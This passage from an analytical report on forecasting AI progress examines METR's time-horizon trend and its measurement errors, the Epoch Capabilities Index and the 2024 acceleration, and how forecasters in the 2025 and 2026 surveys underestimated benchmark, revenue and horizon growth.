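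Cotra gives a reason to expect flattening. Several people can't usefully share the hour-long task of debugging one failed test, but a project that takes one person a month usually splits into parts, with a design document and separate tickets. An AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects, with some copies planning and others doing the parts.

Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into short tasks will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR tries to exclude work that splits easily, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This distinction is harder to draw for longer tasks, and one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead.

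### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Human times are uncertain even for tasks that people have completed. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are probably overestimates on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. He thought that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

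*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined how these errors in the human times affect the doubling time. METR's original analysis treats each human time as exact, whereas the reanalysis allowed for guesses, failed attempts and small numbers of attempts.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Ranges for horizons widen by 14% |
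| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Any of the variations | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

Including failed attempts raises the horizons because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish the task. If METR drops that attempt, only the faster people count. Kwa had defended dropping failed attempts, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

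The doubling time is stable because if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, and the whole line moves up without changing its slope. The date at which the horizon crosses a fixed threshold does move, by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the recent pace and more than eight at the old one. An error of four months is tolerable in a forecast several years ahead, but it could use up most of the lead time of a warning.

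An error that grows with task length would change the slope as well. Suppose METR's times were right for short tasks but double the true figure for tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon. That horizon would then be 160 minutes instead of 320, and the doubling time since the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would be 4.4 months instead of 3.7. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham had raised a version of this worry. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged the speed-up in 2025.

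METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the harder tasks would look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. The two errors would partly cancel, but nobody knows their sizes.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, made a different criticism of the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do the work that the companies' own staff give them. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

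In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examined where its agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

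The two posts are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail half of those that take three hours. But the second gives a much better idea of what a researcher can safely hand over. The type of work also matters a great deal, and a single time horizon doesn't show how performance varies between types.

Some of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation. He converted the newest models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style horizons instead of using METR's measurements of those models. For the best model on 1 September, this gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. (Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes.) METR later estimated Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of only 4 hours,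 or 10 hours with a much steeper slope of 1.

Comparing horizons at a 50% success rate avoids the conversion, which is the shakiest step in Naam's argument. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is probably two or three hours. METR's 50% horizon for Astra is 40 hours, 13 to 20 times as long. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's agents may have used several models, but the gap is still large.

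METR has cautioned that its tasks are self-contained and that the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task on its scale is therefore one that a new contractor could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the code would be faster. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. Kwa wrote that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and that those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

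In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from readers: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are so badly specified that nobody could complete them, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon tenfold, from 30 minutes to 3 for an agent whose 50% horizon on the possible tasks is five hours. Kwa had made the same point about METR's own suite, where a few broken tasks would reduce every model's 99% horizon to zero.

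The benchmark would still give useful early warning if the gap between it and real work were constant. If real work lagged by a factor of 20 and both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would match their benchmark performance in daily work about 16 months later. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a growth rate, especially if its staff gave the agents harder work as the models improved.

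Which horizon to use depends on the danger being forecast. For a forecast of when AI can take over a research group's work, the internal data resemble that work more closely. Breaking into a computer is more like one of METR's tasks, because the attacker can check at once whether an attempt worked and try again if it failed.

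## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks into one trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for general ability, on a scale with no maximum. Epoch AI calculates it mostly from existing benchmark scores, so it takes much less work than METR's method, which needs long tasks, human timings and a week or two of testing for each model.

Epoch AI built the index because any single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Models saturated even SWE-bench Verified in under two years, so a trend through its scores can't cover much more time than that.

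### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They gave each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model must gain about 13 points on the index's current scale. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it must gain about 35. The equation relating ability to score comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat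 different exams.

Suppose model X was tested only on an easy benchmark, model Z only on a hard one, and model Y on both. The scale needs a fixed point, so we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as the researchers did with WinoGrande.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability if the hard slope is 1 | Ability if the hard slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not taken | 0 | 0 |
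| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 4 | 3 |

X's score of 50% puts its ability at 0, and Y's 88% puts its ability at 2. If the hard benchmark's slope is 1, Y's score of 27% on it means that Y's ability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Z's 73% puts its ability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark, but their abilities are now on the same scale, and X should score about 5% on the hard benchmark.

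The weak point in this estimate is the hard benchmark's slope. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, the benchmark's difficulty is 2.5 and Z's ability is only 3. If the three models came out a year apart, progress was steady with a slope of 1, but its pace fell by half with a slope of 2. These four scores aren't enough to tell which slope is right, but testing a fourth model on both benchmarks could be. If that model scored 95% on the easy benchmark, it should score about 50% on the hard one with a slope of 1, and about 73% with a slope of 2.

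For this reason the researchers kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They then computed the set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores.

The fit is decent but not precise. The researchers report a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a predicted score typically misses by about 10 percentage points. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, while Gemini models did the opposite. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models have yet scored well on them.

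The researchers also looked for signs that developers had trained for the tests. They compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. This is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI has rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one of the paper's units about 24 points. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a switch to a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Anthropic used its own internal version, the AECI, in assessing Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

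A model's ECI score can change without anyone retesting the model, because each new benchmark result enters the joint calculation that produces every score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight. Still, if a government set a warning threshold in ECI points, a model could move above or below it when Epoch AI added a benchmark.

### The projection to 2028

To measure progress, the researchers used only models that set a new record on release. The ability of these models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on the current scale, or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line, even though release dates were not used to calculate the abilities.

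Extending the line gives an ability score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The gap between that score and the best models of late 2025 is three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Because the score is hard to interpret, the researchers converted it into METR's time horizon. Among models with both measurements, ability predicted the logarithm of the horizon well, with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). The converted projection is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

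The paper's conversion formula gives 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours, so the projected task would take a person about 2,800 hours, well over a working year. METR's original seven-month doubling, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon, gives 167 hours for the same month. Most of the difference comes from the rate, since 0.55 units a year means doubling about every four months.

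The starting date of the record affects the forecast more than the stated interval suggests. The main analysis begins in 2023 because earlier scores are sparse. Including the earlier models lowers estimated growth to 0.42 units a year and the projected ability for 2028 to about 3.8. By the same formula, that ability corresponds to a horizon of about 210 hours, or 1.3 of the paper's long weeks, which is below the 95% interval.

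The researchers tested the method on past data once, by extending the trend from the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, first came out that month and set every record from then on. The researchers chose the date as a hard case, so the small error is encouraging, but one test cannot show how large the error usually is.

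A straight line also leaves out the causes of progress. The researchers used families of models that differed only in size to estimate how much progress comes from better methods. They estimated that if training compute stopped growing, better methods would still raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. A slowdown in spending on compute could therefore reduce the pace of progress by anything from a small fraction to most of it.

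### How soon would a speed-up show?

If AI systems began to do much of the work of AI research, progress might suddenly accelerate, and a long, unified trend is a natural place to look for this. The researchers fit two straight lines that meet at a break point and let the computer choose the date of the break. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor, they count this as a detected acceleration.

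The researchers used simulated data, where they knew the right answer, to test how quickly the method detects an acceleration. They simulated models whose abilities rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, added random noise, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and ran the usual calculation on the results. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the realistic level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, an eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

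The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a real doubling occurs in one of every ten periods that a forecaster checks, and the method never misses one. In 100 periods there would be 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of the alarms would be true. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, most alarms would be false. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

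Two to three months may also be optimistic. Only 17 models set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025, or about one every three months, so an alarm that quick would usually depend on a single new model. The benchmarks in the simulations also got harder at a constant rate, so the tests can't show what would happen if benchmarks changed in kind, as some people think they did in 2024.

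### The acceleration of 2024

When the researchers ran the method on real scores, it dated a break in the trend to April 2024. Growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an alarm. A separate Epoch AI analysis of 149 models, including some from before 2023, found nearly the same date.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
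|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used criteria that penalise the extra line. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, two lines scored better than one 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on a stricter one. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in the same year. The evidence that progress accelerated is fairly good, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth curve would fit better than a sudden break.

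The date is odd if reasoning models caused the faster growth, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the best estimate and after the end of the interval. The mismatch is probably because the method forces the two lines to meet. If the new models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the fitted lines can only reproduce the jump if the steeper one starts early.

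Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) removed that restriction. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Across the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6.

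A forecaster in late 2024 could not have used that second line with confidence. The first two reasoning models to set records were o1-mini, with 136.6 points, and o1, with 142.7 points three months later. A line through them rises by 23 points a year, far more than the 14 points a year that followed. The analysis that dated the break to April 2024 used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the faster trend began.

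The choice of curve still matters, because curves that give similar forecasts over six months can give very different ones over three years. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. One type it tested, the hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI points out that models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The speed-up may therefore cover a narrower range of tasks than the term "AI capabilities" suggests. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models,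 too little to rule out a break in the trend.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

All of this assumes that a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. In his view, AI measures can rank models, but the distances between models depend on the measure, and so does any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

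METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at about 5 and 12 hours. On the logarithm of the horizon, which rises roughly in step with the ECI, this increase was one good step among many. If ability were proportional to the horizon itself, the increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. The ECI has odd results too, such as making the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 nearly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive.

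The distances between models on the ECI come from the logistic curve, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The researchers assumed this shape, and straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fit just as well. Lewis concedes that using a different curve would not change the broad trend. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, whether it tests chess puzzles or software repair. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

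He also offers an explanation for the 2024 break. Around that time, benchmark designers released many new tests, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. These tests may have skewed the whole scale towards those models' strengths. His evidence is that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. He adds that METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones and that its trend bends near the join, so METR's data may not independently confirm the break. On this account, WeirdML shows no break because it is a single benchmark, with no changing mix of tests.

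Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the newer tests were simply sharper and the calculation had correctly allowed for that. The natural check would be to recalculate the index from older benchmarks alone. Lewis did not do this, but he expects that most of the acceleration would remain.

The separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models partly answer Lewis's argument. If the scale were stretched above 135 points, so that a small real gain there looked large, any model passing through that region would appear to speed up. But GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, reached only 137 points in February 2025, two months after o1 had reached 142. The two groups moved at different speeds along the same part of the scale, which stretching cannot explain. A tilt towards reasoning could explain it, and that half of his argument still holds.

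A more general reply is that a forecaster needs only a scale on which past trends have predicted later results, not the true scale of ability, if there is one. A reader's comment on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that temperature has the same problem. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, but engineers can still work with the scale because they keep checking whether their models predict the outcomes they need. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is a check of this kind.

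This reply defends forecasts better than it defends claims about acceleration. Knowing that a model has passed a threshold requires only the order of models, which Lewis accepts, but estimating the lead time requires a rate, which depends on the scale. Opus 4.6 came out between two and three months after Opus 4.5. Extending their time horizons in a straight line gives 40 hours about ten months after Opus 4.6, while extending the logarithms gives 40 hours after three or four months. GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours by September, seven months after Opus 4.6, though on a new set of tasks. Two models are too few to choose a scale, but a long record of forecasts made on both scales would show which to trust.

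### Four abilities instead of one

The uneven results of Claude and Gemini suggest another improvement, which is to give each model more than one score. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. A more ambitious version of the index, from the summer of 2026, scores every model on four abilities and places groups of people on the same scales.

A single ability scale cannot represent both people and models well, because they find different benchmarks hard. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy, but even skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, slightly below the 25% they would get by guessing. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI. The four-ability version weights the abilities differently for each benchmark, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The abilities that emerged correspond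 roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the older question-and-answer tests. This version predicts left-out scores much better than the single-ability version does.

The extra detail requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible pairings have a score, and repeated calculations gave different answers until the modellers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. The second assumption is a reasonable guess, but it builds some progress into the abilities before anyone fits a trend to them.

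In the main solution, models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge by the end of August 2026. They were level with a skilled generalist on long tasks, and on puzzles they were between the average person and the experts. If recent rates of progress continue, models will match a domain expert on puzzles by spring 2027 and overtake a committee of experts on long tasks by mid-2027.

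Four of the ten runs converged on a different solution, in which models were still below the average person on puzzles but about to pass every human group on long tasks. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The comparison on long tasks rests on a handful of human measurements, so timing more people would probably narrow the forecast more than testing more models.

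## The forecasting surveys of 2025 and 2026

A forecaster with a trend, such as the one through the Epoch Capabilities Index, still has to decide how far to trust it. A survey by AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, shows how people make that decision. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It gave respondents the best score so far on each of five benchmarks, usually with a human score and sometimes with older AI scores, and asked what the best score would be at the end of 2025.

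*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) covers 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had worked or studied in AI, though most of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were much more bullish than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022.

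### Five benchmark forecasts

RE-Bench, the first benchmark in the table, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A model scores 0 if its solution performs as well as the code it started with, and 1 if it performs as well as a strong reference solution. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer.

| Benchmark | Best score shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
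| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast's apparent near-perfect accuracy was largely luck. OpenAI announced o3 three weeks into the survey, raising the best known score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI says that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two medians near 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% fell between the two. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, FrontierMath would have been its worst benchmark forecast. The 24% was also OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI measured the final result and never got more than 18.7% from o3.

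For Cybench, AI Digest gave respondents an outdated record of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The respondents' forecast of 62% amounted to tripling the odds of solving a task from the 35% record. Tripling the odds from 45% gives 71%, so the old figure could account for nearly half of the 20-point miss.

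The respondents' written reasons help explain the rest. Some called the tasks hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because such scores would attract scrutiny. Anthropic nonetheless reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran. This second group was partly predicting what companies would publish, and its forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for anyone using them as a warning.

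A much smaller group did better on Cybench. Metaculus asked its users the same questions in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, and eight of them gave a combined forecast of 70.3%. Ten users gave 70.8% for OSWorld, which was also closer than the forecast from AI Digest's respondents. Twelve gave 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, which was slightly further off than theirs. Metaculus lets people revise their answers, so some of these forecasts may have used later information.

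After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the forecast error from 6 points to 13. The corrected score is about the same as the 72.4% that computer science students averaged. It is hard to compare with the 24.5% that respondents saw, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

OSWorld is still a useful case because respondents also saw an older score, 12.24% from April 2024. A logistic curve through that score and the newer one gives about 54% for the end of 2025. The median respondent's forecast was higher than that and closer to the actual result. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% was too high for its target date, but Claude Mythos Preview passed it in April 2026.

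The RE-Bench forecast may also have been less accurate than it looks. The result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. The share was 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is an improvement on the Hypermind forecasters of 2021, who were far too confident, although only about two in five respondents gave an interval.

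### Revenue and biological risk

Only 58% of the forecasters' intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the actual result. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The starting figure for revenue was also old. AI Digest gave $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the newer figure. The old baseline therefore explains less than half of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 in a single year. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when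 about 0.6% did.

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could reach the higher rating either by inventing new kinds of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to do the first, and they underestimated how soon models would do the second. The outcome is less clear-cut than a benchmark score because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would not be able to resolve the question. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

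### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). Users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, traded on some of the same questions. In March, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* implied a median of about 3.9 months.

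Cotra published forecasts of similar quantities in mid-January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The Forecasting Research Institute also collects such forecasts every month from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined that panel in August 2025, compared many of the forecasts with what had happened. His article is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

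| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | Median | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours, September |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours, May |
| Doubling time of the horizon | Manifold, March 2026 | 3.9 months | about 3.6 months, November |
| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94%, September |
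| FrontierMath | Cotra, January 2026 | about 80% | 94%, September |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion, July |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra, January 2026 | $110 billion | at least $100 billion, July |

The later forecasts in the table are generally better, as expected, since they covered less time and drew on more data. Cotra's forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to a plain extrapolation, since the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. The March odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* gave a median of about 172, so its users expected slightly faster progress than the trend.

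### Why Cotra gave up her 24-hour forecast

When Cotra made her forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Extrapolating METR's long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress since 2024 looked faster, but she couldn't tell whether that would last, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40. The median implies a doubling time of between five and six months, roughly midway between the old pace and the new one.

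Cotra retracted that forecast about seven weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally, because its range was so wide, and put more weight on the long tasks that the model had solved, four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for that month was a horizon of more than 100 hours.

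Her first forecast was certainly too low, and her second may prove too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 80 hours at the end of December, more than three times her January median and twice her 80th percentile. The browser and the compiler may have raised her second forecast, because their specifications were unusually precise and she says that agents have much longer horizons on such work than on METR's tasks.

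Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same time. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its members cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, citing METR's revised tasks as well as the new models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who was not much moved when Opus 4.5 beat his expectations, because some models are bound to be large jumps, but who changed his mind when Opus 4.6 beat them again. Waiting for a second surprise is a sensible way to tell a single large jump from a faster trend, but it delays the update by the months between the two releases. All these forecasters were looking at the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

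Cotra had also made forecasts about ten practical tasks, which she scored in August with help from two AI models in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given five of the tasks about an 80% chance each of being done by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20% each. Of the first five, AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a passable visual novel. She could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as achieved, and only "in spirit", because readers doubted that AI could write up its proofs well enough. No AI had come close to organising a wedding.

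Overall she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

### The LEAP panel and the old trend

LEAP's respondents had more reason than Cotra to expect fast progress, because METR had published its revised trend and its measurement of Opus 4.6 by the time they answered, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year: 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

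Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. Horizons had been growing faster than that for two years. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the frontier had already made most of the gain that the experts had forecast for the whole year.

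The panel's longer-term forecast was more cautious still. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even the seven-month trend would reach that horizon earlier, in the autumn of 2027.

The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts, although in the 2022 tournament they expected much slower progress. They have also changed their views more. The institute asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. Most people's ratings changed by less than a point.

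In one early LEAP question, panellists gave the chance that each of three scenarios of AI progress would best match reality. The institute reported the answers as plain probabilities of the scenarios. This made the panel look more confident than it was, because a scenario can be the best match of three and still be wrong in most of its details. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute agreed to correct it.

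### Who underestimated progress most

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were usually the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He judged that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. The ranking fits the 2022 tournament, where experts also beat superforecasters on AI. But Todd chose which forecasts to include, and company leaders' statements are much less precise than survey answers.

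His own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Part of the later rise may come from Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems. If about a third of the old problems were impossible to answer correctly, a score of 94% on sound problems would have been about 63% on the old set, still nearly twice his forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, forecasting six hours when most people expected about three.

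Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Like Cotra, he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and he often settled halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He had also been thinking in percentage points. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%. Extrapolating on the logit scale avoids this mistake. Todd says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

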